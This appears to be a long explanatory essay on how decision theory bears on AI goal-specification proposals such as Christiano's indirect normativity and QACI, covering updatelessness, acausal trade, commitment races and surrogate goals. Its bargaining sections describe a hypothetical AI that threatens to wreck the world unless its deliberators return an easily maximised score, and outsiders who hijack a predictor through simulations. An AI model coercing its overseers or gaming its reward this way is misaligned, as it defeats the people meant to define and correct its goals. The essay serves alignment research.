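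Dai's theory concerns which information should affect a choice, and it leaves the connection between policy and world to the agent's prior beliefs. Functional decision theory gives an account of that connection, but in its published formula the agent chooses one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would rather have agents choose whole policies, which makes a difference in some problems with several agents. Suppose two copies of a deliberator, labelled 1 and 2, do well only if they give different verdicts. A policy can assign one verdict to each label, while a copy that considers only its own output has to guess the other's. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) brought functional decision theory into a leading philosophy journal.

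### The argument for being updateless

The argument that the deliberators should be careful even after seeing that the AI helped has two premises. The first, which many opponents accept, is that before looking, the deliberators would want to bind themselves to be careful. The second is that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to do the act without being bound. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that the AI's prediction depends, in the sense that matters for choice, on what the deliberators would do.

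Evidential reasoners who have not yet looked want to bind themselves, because at an accuracy of 0.99 this raises their expected payoff from 1 to about 98. Causal reasoners want to bind themselves only if the AI has not yet gathered its data. Yudkowsky and Soares note that causal reasoners should, by their own theory, abandon that theory for future predictions but keep it for any already under way. The simulated person in Christiano's construction starts thinking after the brain scan, so they are too late to have a causal reason to bind themselves.

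Many causal decision theorists deny that having reason to bind yourself to an act makes the act itself rational. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosopher James Joyce accepts that rational people may have reason to bind themselves to something it would be irrational to do unbound. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, explains how this could be coherent. A standard for judging acts need not be a good guide for living, just as checkmate decides who wins at chess but is little help in choosing a first move. A disposition to deliberate carefully could therefore be best for the deliberators even if deciding hastily would be the best act. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear whether they are judging dispositions or acts.

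Defenders of updatelessness sometimes say that agents who update are inconsistent, since they make plans and then abandon them. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) replies that "sophisticated" choosers never do this, because they foresee what they will later want and make only plans they will keep. A sophisticated evidential committee would know that it was going to be hasty, plan accordingly, and get nothing from the AI. Since this committee is consistent, the argument for updatelessness has to rest on results instead.

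Decision theories are hard to test neutrally by their results. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the orthodox view of the transparent boxes, which is that taking both guarantees you $1,000 more, even though most people who take one leave with a million. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that getting rich in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate evidential reasoning, because the success does not carry over to other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about evidential reasoning but think their own theory succeeds more widely. They concede that someone could invent a predictor to reward any rule, even taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They think Newcomb's predictor is fairer because it responds to what people will do, not how they decide.

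An AI that follows a verdict passes this test easily, because it acts on the conclusion it predicts, however people reach it. If careful deliberation leads to better instructions, the benefit comes from the instructions rather than the style of reasoning. The complaint that predictors reward irrationality is therefore weaker here than in Newcomb's problem.

### Doubts about controlling what is settled

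The idea that a prediction made ten years ago depends on today's verdict is harder to accept, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not mean that anything travels back in time. They say that imagining a different choice with the same prediction is like imagining a working calculator that gives the wrong answer to a sum. But they admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such an impossible supposition, or of how to discover which things depend on which function. They call the second perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

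MacAskill thinks the gap is fatal to functional decision theory. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It would then do better than chance without representing anyone's reasoning, and functional decision theory would seem to recommend taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. So the theory fails to recommend one box in most of the cases that were supposed to support it. One can also imagine a series of predictors, from a crude one that uses nationality to one that models your every thought. The theory's advice would have to switch from two boxes to one somewhere in the series, even though neighbouring predictors barely differ.

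MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical thing computes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the negative of each of our answers if the sign means the same there as here, but the same function as ours if the sign means the opposite. Nothing inside the calculator determines which interpretation is correct.

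These objections matter for the deliberators because an AI would probably predict them by a mixture of methods, perhaps simulating some steps of their reasoning closely and filling in the rest from what it knows about people in general. Functional decision theory favours care if the AI models their reasoning and haste if it relies on statistics about groups like theirs, much as Neal argued on causal grounds. It may give no definite answer for a mixture. Evidential reasoners who cannot see the AI's action avoid this difficulty, since any correlation above the threshold is enough for them. Dai's formula lies somewhere between functional decision theory and evidential reasoning. It requires only the prior probability of each history given a policy, but people who disagree about control will disagree about those probabilities.

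### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb in it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

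Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box, as does updateless reasoning from the point of view of someone who has not yet seen the bomb. A policy of taking that box saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion, when it leads to death. It is the better policy unless you value your life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill replies that when you know exactly what each act will lead to, you should choose the one with the best result, and that any plausible theory must respect this.

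In a mild version of the problem, the AI helps if and only if it predicts that the deliberators would be careful even after seeing that it had not helped. If the AI's accuracy is 0.99, a policy of being careful only when the AI has not helped is worth about 99, while a policy of always being hasty is worth 1. But one time in a hundred, deliberators who follow the better policy will see that the AI has not helped, and will then work for ten years for no benefit.

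This is uncomfortable, but far less so than burning to death, which is what makes Bomb so hard to accept. Once the AI has acted, the value of what it did is fixed, so the most the deliberators can lose through their verdict is their local stake. The objection would be about as strong if careful work meant centuries of misery for them, but it is much weaker if careful work means some extra effort.

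Bomb also requires you to be extraordinarily sure of the predictor's record. Suppose you had thought beforehand that there was a one-in-a-million chance that she tossed a coin. A policy of taking the left-hand box would then have carried a one-in-two-million risk of death, and anyone who valued their life at more than $200 million should have settled on the right-hand box from the start. People will never be sure of an AI's accuracy to one part in a trillion trillion, so updateless deliberators should seldom find that their policy requires a catastrophe. MacAskill could still say that the theory is wrong in principle, since such a case can be imagined.

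### Values the deliberators do not yet have

Everyone who faces Newcomb's problem knows that they want the money. The deliberators are trying to find out what they would value after long reflection, which nobody knows, so they don't have the U they need to calculate EU(f).

They could use the values they start with. But then the opinions that the deliberation was supposed to improve would decide the policy, and the policy would decide the verdict. Alternatively, they could average over the values they might reach. Suppose they think it equally likely that they will conclude that only wilderness matters or that only cities matter. They can return a verdict for wilderness alone, for cities alone, or for a compromise:

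| Verdict | Worth if only wilderness matters | Worth if only cities matter |
|---|---|---|
| Wilderness alone | 10 | 0 |
| Cities alone | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 8 | 5 |

If they score every outcome by an even mixture of the two standards, the compromise gets 6.5 and each of the others gets 5. The best policy is then to return the compromise whatever they conclude, so the deliberation would have no effect on the verdict. Even if centuries of thought convinced them that cities were worth nothing, they would still ask for some cities.

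They could instead score each outcome by the standard they would have reached in that case. A policy of reporting whatever they find then scores 10 in either case and beats the compromise. Scoring this way treats reflection as the discovery of values they had all along, whereas using the mixture treats it as a change of taste that their earlier selves might reasonably want some protection against. Updateless decision theory does not determine which is right, and the choice depends on metaethical questions that the designers hoped to leave to the deliberators. Christiano's definition of value as whatever he would conclude after reflection fits the discovery view better.

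The objection is much weaker for the choice between care and haste. On almost any values they might reach, the fate of the world matters more than ten years of their own work, so they can adopt a policy of care at the start and leave the content of the verdict open. This might fail if they came to think that their own community, perhaps trillions of simulated people, mattered more than the world outside, because the local stake would then no longer be small. But a policy can allow for this too, if they think of it in time.

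### Committing and learning

Deliberators may not think of everything in time, a problem Soto raises for updatelessness in general. Soto starts from counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009. Someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent pays even after the coin lands heads, when paying just loses $100.

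The game works the same way with a digit of pi you have not calculated instead of a coin. If you learn the digit and let it guide your choice, you lose the advantage of having committed. But learning mathematics is useful in many other ways. Soto argues that every piece of information presents this trade-off between the benefits of learning and commitment.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, since they can learn something and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the trade-off is about whether to let an action *depend* on the information. No rule settles this for agents with different beliefs, so each has to judge from its own prior, before learning what might show its judgement to be mistaken. In the related exchange *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*,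 one participant added that a prior has to stop somewhere, and that this happens well before anyone knows enough to commit to something forever. The consequences can be serious when several agents each hurry to commit before learning what the others will do.

Deliberators who adopt a policy on their first day do so when they know least. If they wait a thousand years, they will choose more wisely, but by then they may have worked out what the AI predicted. They could instead reason as if it were before they saw the AI's action, before the brain scan, or even before they knew that any AI existed. Each of these starting points might favour a different policy, and it is not obvious which one they should use.

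Partial updatelessness is a middle option in which an agent lets some kinds of information affect its choices and ignores others. Partially updateless theories can't all be ranked from less to more updateless, because two of them may ignore different things, so Soto describes them as a lattice. One commenter suggested that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe, so that they always have reason to think clearly.

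This suggestion oddly makes the deliberators' care depend on how they learn about the AI's action. A committee that reads about it in the news has made an observation, so it would stay careful. Christiano's deliberators would become hasty, because they would learn the same fact by running a simulation, which is a calculation. Soto doubts that anyone can sharply separate observations from calculations, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of logic or meaning and truths of fact.

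The deliberators would do better to learn freely about ethics and the world but ignore the AI's prediction when deciding how hard to work. That prediction can still be evidence about ethics. If an accurate AI has spent ten years restoring wilderness, that is some evidence that careful reflection favours wilderness. But if the deliberators endorsed whatever the AI had done, every prediction would come true and the AI's goal would no longer constrain it. They can therefore recognise on the first day that they have a reason to reach their conclusions about value without relying on the AI's.

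### Leaving decision theory to the deliberation

Perhaps the designers need not settle any of these questions. Christiano's indirect decision theory, which scores actions with U′, would leave them to the deliberators. On Arbital, he admits that this feels like a cheat but thinks it isn't one, because the designers avoid only a philosophical commitment and the AI must still be able to reason about what its actions would lead to.

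Christiano worries mainly about how capable AIs will work internally. They are unlikely to score every possible action and pick the best, since they must also decide what to think about. If the only workable way to organise such a system is around the expected utility of possible worlds, scoring actions may not be an adequate substitute. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though not a very strong one.

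The deliberators also need a decision theory to decide how to deliberate. If they reason causally and have a local stake, an AI that predicts them by inference should expect a hasty verdict. It would then act on whatever decision theory hasty deliberators would choose. Leaving the choice of decision theory to the deliberators does not help if they have no reason to take care.

Letting the deliberators see the AI's action causes a further problem. Christiano's AI maximises the expected score of an action. The scores are fixed but unknown to the AI, so he needs no special account of what follows from the action. But deliberators who watched the AI act might change their scores in response, so the AI's choice would affect the score it received, or at least be evidence about it. The AI would need a decision theory to handle this before the deliberators had given it one.

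Leake's one-shot QACI avoids some of these difficulties. The AI takes only one action, but Leake argues that this is no real limitation, because the action can be the program for a continuous AI, which keeps observing and acting. The one-shot AI has to design that program to work in a world that contains it, even if the one-shot AI has no concept of its own place in the world. In Leake's proposal, one large hypothetical network of question-and-answer intervals decides on a better goal, decision process or AI design, and the one-shot AI carries out the result.

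Leake is less confident that this also delegates decision theory. The AI might arrive at a convenient substitute for the theory people would want. Leake would rely on the users in the intervals to name the theory they prefer. Like Christiano's scheme, this assumes the users have already decided to do the job well.

QACI users would probably take care, more because of their circumstances than because of delegation. A QACI user cannot see what the AI has done, so evidential and updateless reasoning both favour care once the AI predicts the user accurately enough. If the AI simulates the user, causal reasoning also favours care, by Neal's argument. The user can therefore begin without knowing which decision theory is correct. Problems could arise later in the chain if earlier users worked out what the AI would do and passed it on in their notes.

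Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, examines more precisely when delegation works. An approval-directed agent chooses actions to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each action by its expected utility. The agent and the overseer may have conflicting decision theories. Oesterheld shows that the outcome depends on what the overseer looks at.

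Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent ends up with, the score reflects that amount, and the agent pursues money according to its own decision theory. If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, an evidential overseer will score one box at $900,000 and two at $101,000. Even a causal agent will then take one box, because its choice causes its score. A causal overseer would give two boxes the higher score, and even an evidential agent would take both.

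| | The overseer sees the money | The overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent, evidential overseer | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Evidential agent, causal overseer | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave decision theory to the overseer should have the overseer score an action before learning anything new about its results. This makes the score less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the action and the world, the designers have to get both the agent's and the overseer's decision theories right.

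This result distinguishes two of Christiano's ideas that otherwise look alike. In indirect decision theory, the deliberators score the action itself, so their decision theory should prevail over the AI's. In his 2012 construction, they can set their number after watching a simulation of what the AI does. They would then be scoring results, and the AI's decision theory would matter again. Designers who wanted to delegate decision theory to the deliberators would have to tell them not to score results, even though that seems the obvious way to judge an action.

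Oesterheld's proof takes the overseer's method of scoring as given. It does not cover an overseer who wonders what to report because the agent is predicting the report. The model also leaves out non-causal links between decisions, such as the link between two copies of a program, and the choice between acts and policies. These omitted features make the deliberators' own choice difficult, so the theorem shows whose decision theory will guide the AI but not which one the deliberators should use.

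A hasty verdict might do limited harm in some designs. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an apathetic overseer who judges actions superficially gets an agent that behaves half-heartedly, and someone soon notices. But this safeguard requires a real overseer who sees what is happening and can start again. If the deliberation is hypothetical, the AI may act once on a poor verdict that nobody actually gave.

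All these proposals therefore move the problem into the deliberation, where it depends on the deliberators' habits of reasoning. The designers can influence those habits because they choose the deliberators before the AI predicts anything. Even designers who reason strictly causally have reason to choose people who would be careful after seeing that the AI had already helped, since that choice affects what the AI will predict.

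## Bargaining between the deliberators and the AI

An AI built to Christiano's 2012 design aims to maximize the number the deliberators return, so it has a reason to behave in whatever way would lead them to return a high one. This differs from Newcomb's problem, where the being predicts people's choices but wants nothing from them.

The AI cannot send the deliberators a message, but before settling on a verdict they may consider how it would respond to each one they might give. Their verdict then depends on what they expect the AI to do and, if they reason well, on what it would actually do. The AI can work this out too, and can look for the way of behaving that, once the deliberators had discovered it, would lead them to the verdict that suits it best. Each side's choice then depends on what the other would do, even though the two never communicate.

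### The 2012 objection

Readers noticed this problem in the first online discussion of Christiano's proposal. One commenter worried that the AI would use "acausal control", influence that comes from being predicted rather than from causing anything, to make the hypothetical human return a definition that is easy to maximise. The deliberators should return a number that is high only if the world goes well, but the AI's job would be much easier if they returned one that is at its maximum whatever happens. On further thought, the commenter took this to be a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of verdict the deliberators give.

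The AI might use a threat to make the deliberators return the easy number. It adopts a rule of wrecking the world unless they do. The deliberators simulate the AI, discover the rule and give in, as the AI predicted. The AI then has its maximum score and no further reason to help anyone.

Another participant replied that the AI cannot control deliberators who do not listen to it, and that they should take no input and return their result blindly. The participant compared this to a reversed AI box. An AI box is a sealed environment that stops an AI from influencing people outside, and here the people are inside and have to keep the AI out. The participant added that running the AI inside the deliberators' simulated world would be dangerous, but that this is not a new problem because running any other hostile AI there would also be dangerous. The first commenter accepted this last point.

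Christiano answered that the deliberators would ignore the AI only until they were powerful enough, and would then let it in because that is how they would control it. The participant who had compared the scheme to a reversed AI box objected that the AI is meant to control how high the number is, by improving the world, but must not control the people who are still deciding what the number will measure.

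Christiano was more relaxed about this boundary. He thought deliberators could steer a simulated AI in detail by basing their number on what it did. They could, for example, encourage it to replace itself with a different sort of agent. He added that they could watch the AI reason about them before they decided its reward.

Watching would let the deliberators give a low number to an AI that they caught planning to frighten them, but it would also be how they learned of the threat. Taking no input does not completely prevent the AI from influencing them. They know from the scheme itself that an AI is predicting them, and roughly what it wants, so they can guess what it might threaten. That guess could frighten them as effectively as a simulation. The reply therefore protects only deliberators who also refuse to act on their guesses.

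### The scheme as a trade

In the same discussion, Wei Dai suggested viewing the proposal as acausal trade. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes this as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate or affect each other. The idea came out of debates about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

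In Christiano's scheme, the AI can act in our world but cares only about the number that one particular computation outputs. The people in that computation care about our world but cannot act in it, so they can offer the AI a high number in exchange for a good world.

Both sides can be generous because the deliberators care about the number only for its effect on the AI, and the AI cares about our world only for its effect on the number. Dai contrasted this with earlier ideas about friendly and unfriendly AIs trading across possible worlds, in which people expected human values to get at best a small share of any world that an unfriendly AI controlled. Here, human values might get almost the whole universe if designers chose the AI's goal and decision procedure carefully. Dai called such an AI "instrumentally friendly".

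The trade fails if the number does not depend on what the AI does, because an AI that expects the same number either way has no reason to help. Christiano's deliberators can make it depend on the AI's behavior by watching a simulation of the AI and choosing the number accordingly, but this leaves them open to threats. They could instead return a rule that scores every possible action or outcome, which they can write without knowing what the AI will do. QACI's final answer is a rule of this kind. However, the deliberators cannot test the rule by seeing how the AI responds to it, and the AI may find a high-scoring action or outcome that they would never have approved.

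Whether the AI helps also depends on its decision theory. A strictly causal AI would regard the number that Christiano's computation returns as a mathematical fact that no action could change, so it would have no reason to help. An evidential or updateless AI could treat making the world good as a way to get a high number. Giving each possible action its own score makes this less of a problem, because the AI's choice of action then determines the score it gets.

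Each side must also predict the other well enough to know what it is getting from the bargain. A commenter on *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025), a research note on interactions without causal contact, points out that a language model inclined to cooperate with distant partners may still fail, because success takes other abilities, possibly quite advanced ones. The deliberators in Christiano's construction could check what the AI does, but a QACI user could only guess. If the user's guess would be the same however the AI behaved, the AI would gain nothing by behaving well.

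Finally, the deliberators have to want what the AI is offering. One reader of Christiano's proposal asked what would happen if people's true values were largely selfish. The simulated people would eventually realise this and have the AI serve them instead of the biological people outside. Christiano said that if he found himself in a hypothetical situation, he would change his view of how much people in such situations matter. The deliberators and the AI could still trade in that case, but people in our world would get little from it.

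### A threat and two ways of answering it

Suppose the deliberators' number ranges from 0 to 1. With a sincere verdict, the number measures how good the world is, and the AI expects to reach 0.9 because it may not succeed completely. With an easy verdict, the number is 1 whatever happens. The AI threatens to wreck the world unless the deliberators give the easy verdict.

| | Value of the world to the deliberators | Number the AI gets |
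|---|---|---|
| Sincere verdict, and the AI helps | 100 | 0.9 |
| Easy verdict, and the AI leaves the world alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sincere verdict, and the AI wrecks the world | −100 | 0 |

Deliberators who answer threats case by case see that the AI has bound itself to carry out its threat, so they would get −100 by refusing and 0 by giving in. They give in. The threat was worthwhile for the AI, which gets 1 instead of 0.9. The deliberators get 0 instead of the 100 they would have received from an AI that expected threats to fail.

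Now suppose their policy is to return a sincere verdict whatever the AI threatens. An AI that predicts this gets 0 if it makes the threat and carries it out, and 0.9 if it helps, so it helps and the deliberators get 100. They do better because they are willing to accept −100, although they never have to if the AI predicts accurately.

The deliberators don't have to be perfectly steadfast to deter a threat. Helping is worth 0.9 to the AI, and threatening is worth g, the probability it assigns to their giving in, so it threatens only if g is above 0.9. A one-in-five chance of resistance is enough to deter it. The AI has little to gain from threatening because a sincere verdict already gives it most of what it wants. If making a good world were so difficult that the AI expected only 0.5 from helping, it would threaten whenever it thought they were more likely than not to give in.

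The deliberators could reduce the temptation by giving honest effort a higher score. Adding the same amount to every score would not help, since it would also raise the score for wrecking the world. They would have to keep the score for a wrecked world at 0 and give, say, 0.99 for any reasonable attempt. But an AI that gets 0.99 for a fair attempt has little to gain from an excellent one, and would take almost no risk to achieve it.

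The AI also needs to make its threat credible. Once it has predicted a sincere verdict, it gets 0 from wrecking the world and 0.9 from helping, so an AI that decided afresh at that point would help. Only an AI that can bind itself, or that follows policies as updateless agents do, would carry out the threat. The kind of reasoning that makes deliberators reliably careful would also make an AI's threats believable.

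Deliberators with a policy of ignoring threats have to distinguish threats from other unwelcome facts. Carrying out this threat would leave the AI worse off by 0.9, and the threat's only purpose is to change the verdict. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying is not making a threat in this sense, because repossession is in the bank's interest anyway. Similarly, if the deliberators find that the AI would badly mismanage an ambitious plan because the plan is beyond its abilities, they are not facing a threat and should change the plan.

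Ignoring threats is costly if the AI threatens people without first considering whether they will give in. Let t be the chance that the AI is of this stubborn kind, and suppose that otherwise it threatens only people who would give in. Deliberators who always give in get 0 from either kind. Those who never give in get −100 from a stubborn AI and 100 from a responsive one:

expected value of never giving in = 100(1 − t) − 100t = 100 − 200t

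Never giving in is therefore better if t is below one half. An AI might become stubborn by deciding on its threat before thinking about the deliberators, and it may have a reason to do so.

### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. They are also "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation. When two of them meet, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the other does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a player wins by being the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window.

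Each agent learns about the other as it thinks. Whether it commits "first" depends on which of the other's commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses, not on clock time. An AI can therefore be in a race with people whose deliberation never takes place. The deliberators' unlimited computer and endless time may even put them at a disadvantage. If they use these to study the AI fully before deciding anything, they will know all its commitments when they choose, while the AI may have made those commitments after only a rough guess about the deliberators.

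Each side therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much, and if both do, their commitments may clash. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different mathematical standard for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they fight an all-out war.

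The deliberators and the AI could clash over something much smaller. Suppose the deliberators commit to giving no score above 0.9 to anything less than the best world possible, and the AI commits to punishing any verdict that would give it less than 0.95. If the AI can make a good world but not the best possible one, it will wreck the world, although both sides would have preferred almost any compromise.

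Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make such foolish commitments, because they would make them before they were wise enough to see the danger. The agents would be better off as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains individually by committing while it still knows little. An AI can also bind itself more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious. But Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless on first hearing of the idea, and is now glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

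### Proposed ways out

The simplest proposal is for an agent to make its own commitment before simulating the other side. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), at first held that an agent that does this can easily resist acausal influence. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on a weaker claim: if both sides race to commit and their commitments clash slightly, the proposed solution might still keep the clash from becoming a disaster.

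Committing before modelling the AI protects the deliberators from its threats, but the AI may have committed first in the same way. Thinking about the other side's incentives is also enough to learn something about it, so by the time the deliberators know that they should commit before modelling the AI, they have already begun to model it.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes a policy of giving in most of the time while still making threats unprofitable. Suppose someone proposes how to split $10 with you. You think $5 each is fair, but they offer you $4, and if you refuse, neither of you gets anything. The policy is to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than 5/6 of $6, which is just under the $5 they would have had from a fair offer.

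In the threat game, the deliberators would give in with a probability slightly below 0.9. A responsive AI would then do better to help, and against a stubborn one they would lose only a little more than 10 on average, instead of 100. If t is the probability that the AI is stubborn, the policy's expected payoff is about 100 − 110t, which is better than always giving in unless t is above about 90 per cent.

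The AI must not be able to predict whether the deliberators will give in, or it would make threats only when it knew they would work. Christiano's deliberators could base the decision on a digit from a calculation too long for any physical machine to run. A QACI user would need some other source of randomness that the AI could not reconstruct.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, doubts that such policies solve the problem. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs.) Replying to a commenter who favoured the policy, DiGiovanni grants that it makes no sense to threaten someone if you know they follow it, but adds that the other party may have committed itself earlier, when it expected you to follow a different policy. For example, two AIs could each instruct a successor to demand 60 per cent of a disputed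 resource before learning that the other had done the same.

The alternative in DiGiovanni's agenda is to make failed bargaining less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties negotiate that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. They don't need to agree on what is fair. One kind is a renegotiation clause. Each party bargains as it otherwise would, but if this leads to conflict, each proposes a less harmful outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match.

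Another kind is a surrogate goal, which gives the other party something harmless to threaten. The deliberators might resolve to act as if a certain pattern on the far side of the Moon were as bad as a wrecked world. If the AI then threatened to draw the pattern and they refused to give in, nobody would get hurt.

They would have to make this threat slightly more attractive to the AI than the real one, for example by giving it 0.01 for drawing the pattern and 0 for wrecking the world. The AI would then make threats when it thought the probability of them giving in was above 0.899 instead of 0.9, but avoiding catastrophe is worth this small increase in threats. However, the deliberators would be acting on a fear they did not have, so their verdict would no longer be fully sincere.

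Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* says that a threatener who thinks the surrogate goal is a ruse will threaten the original goal instead, which is no worse than if nobody had adopted a surrogate. An AI that predicts the deliberators accurately would know whether their response to the pattern was genuine. But according to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Parties who expect conflict to do little harm may also demand more, so others may refuse to take part unless they can rule out these higher demands.

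The deliberators and the AI cannot talk to each other, so they cannot use easier remedies, such as agreeing on a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding. They can use a renegotiation clause or a surrogate goal only if each side thinks of it independently and correctly predicts that the other will too.

### Other parties who might simulate the situation

Someone other than the AI or the deliberators could also influence the AI's prediction. Christiano discusses this in *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, for an AI that carries out tasks by predicting what its user would do and doing the same. A third party with enough computing power, perhaps far away or even a future civilisation, might run many simulations of the AI's situation in which something else takes the user's place. If the AI thought it was probably in one of these simulations, its most accurate prediction would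 be whatever the third party had arranged for the "user" to do. The AI could then do things the real user would not, even though copying the user seems safe.

Self-locating uncertainty can help deliberators by giving causal reasoners a reason to be careful, but it also makes the predictor vulnerable, because an outsider can exploit it without affecting the real user's judgement.

Christiano suggests that designers could use many AI systems and pass each correction on to all of them, so that no single failure does great damage. A second system could also watch for cases that a user might judge to be a critical failure, and call in a human even if the chance of one was tiny. These defences depend on real people who can correct the AI, so they would not help much with a deliberation that never takes place, where no one could check the prediction against an actual verdict.

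A precise definition of the person whose judgement counts, like the one in Christiano's 2012 construction, would help with this problem if the AI could run the definition. If running it takes too much computation, the AI has to rely on its beliefs about what the defined person would do. It would also have to understand the definition well enough to be sure that nobody had tampered with it.

The defences that Christiano finds most promising require designers to understand how the AI thinks. A person doing a task does not normally wonder whether the instructions come through a genuine channel or whether a human is really at the other end, and an AI that imitates the person ideally would not either. It could know that simulated copies of it might exist and still do what the human would do. Christiano sees no way to rule the problem out reliably, but he expects people to find one. He thinks the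 problem is probably not a deal-breaker, partly because even fairly weak systems should show such failures long before the failures become catastrophic. That is less reassuring for a scheme like QACI, in which the AI may take just one action.

### Refusing to model the AI, or modelling it under a fixed policy

Like Christiano's imitator, the deliberators could know that an AI was predicting them but keep working out what is good without asking how the AI would respond. Their verdict would have to list the terms of exchange, because they could not set a number by watching the AI. Threats could not influence them, because they would never check whether the AI was making any. The drawback is that they would have to foresee, by thought alone, every way an AI might satisfy the letter of their verdict while defeating its purpose. This option suits a QACI user, who could not simulate the AI anyway.

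To return a single number, Christiano's deliberators have to model the AI. They could write down a policy before running the first simulation. Under it, the number would depend only on how good the AI makes the world, and they would give in to threats too rarely for threats to be worthwhile. They could then study the AI as closely as they liked, and correct a badly designed reward before it did any harm. But the policy would be only as good as their understanding when they wrote it, and a stubborn AI could still make them worse off for following it.

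The deliberators might refuse to model the AI at first and start only once they understood threats and commitments well enough. This is close to Christiano's suggestion that they start once they are powerful enough. But they would have to develop that understanding without examining the AI they most needed it for.

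## Adjusting the verdict for prediction error

Whatever the deliberators decide about threats and bargains, their verdict affects the world only through the AI's prediction of it, which will be somewhat wrong. If they know how the AI tends to err, they could give a verdict they do not quite believe in, chosen so that the AI's mistaken guess matches the verdict they do believe in. But an AI that predicts people well will also predict this adjustment, which changes the guess they were trying to correct.

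### How predictions go wrong

Some errors are random. Suppose the verdict is a number, and the AI's guesses are too high as often as they are too low. If the deliberators raise the verdict by 5, every guess rises by 5, and the guesses now centre on the wrong number. Adjusting the verdict helps only if errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. If the number is the dose of a drug that does little harm in small amounts but kills in large ones, the deliberators should ask for somewhat less than the ideal dose.

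Other errors bias the prediction towards what the AI expected before it studied the group. An AI that knows little about a group has to rely on what it knows about people in general, so it tends to predict a conventional verdict even when the group would reach an unusual one.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured this pull in "digital twins", language models set up to answer as particular people would. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the person's answer, but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave when it knew nothing about the person. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was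 about 0.20.

A predictor with little information should keep its guesses near the average, so a narrow spread is not always a fault. If guesses correlate with the real answers at only 0.2, average squared error is smallest when the guesses have a fifth of the real answers' spread. But the twins also made errors that caution does not explain. They relied on demographic stereotypes, knew facts that the people did not, and chose the textbook answer more often. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found that twins behaved "less like human decision-makers than like Homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. An AI with this bias might expect the deliberators to accept a clever argument for haste that real people would dismiss.

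A predictor can also be right about people on average and predict almost nothing about how one person differs from another. In a framing test reported by Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, changing the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their digital twins' answers by 0.94, which is fairly close. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. On different questions, where a person's political party was directly relevant, the best of six models reached an average correlation of 0.22.

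These studies used short survey questions. A long deliberation might be easier to predict if thoughtful people tend to converge, or harder if small early differences grow. One reader of Christiano's 2012 proposal expected early differences to grow, because the simulated person's first decisions about their surroundings would affect all the later ones.

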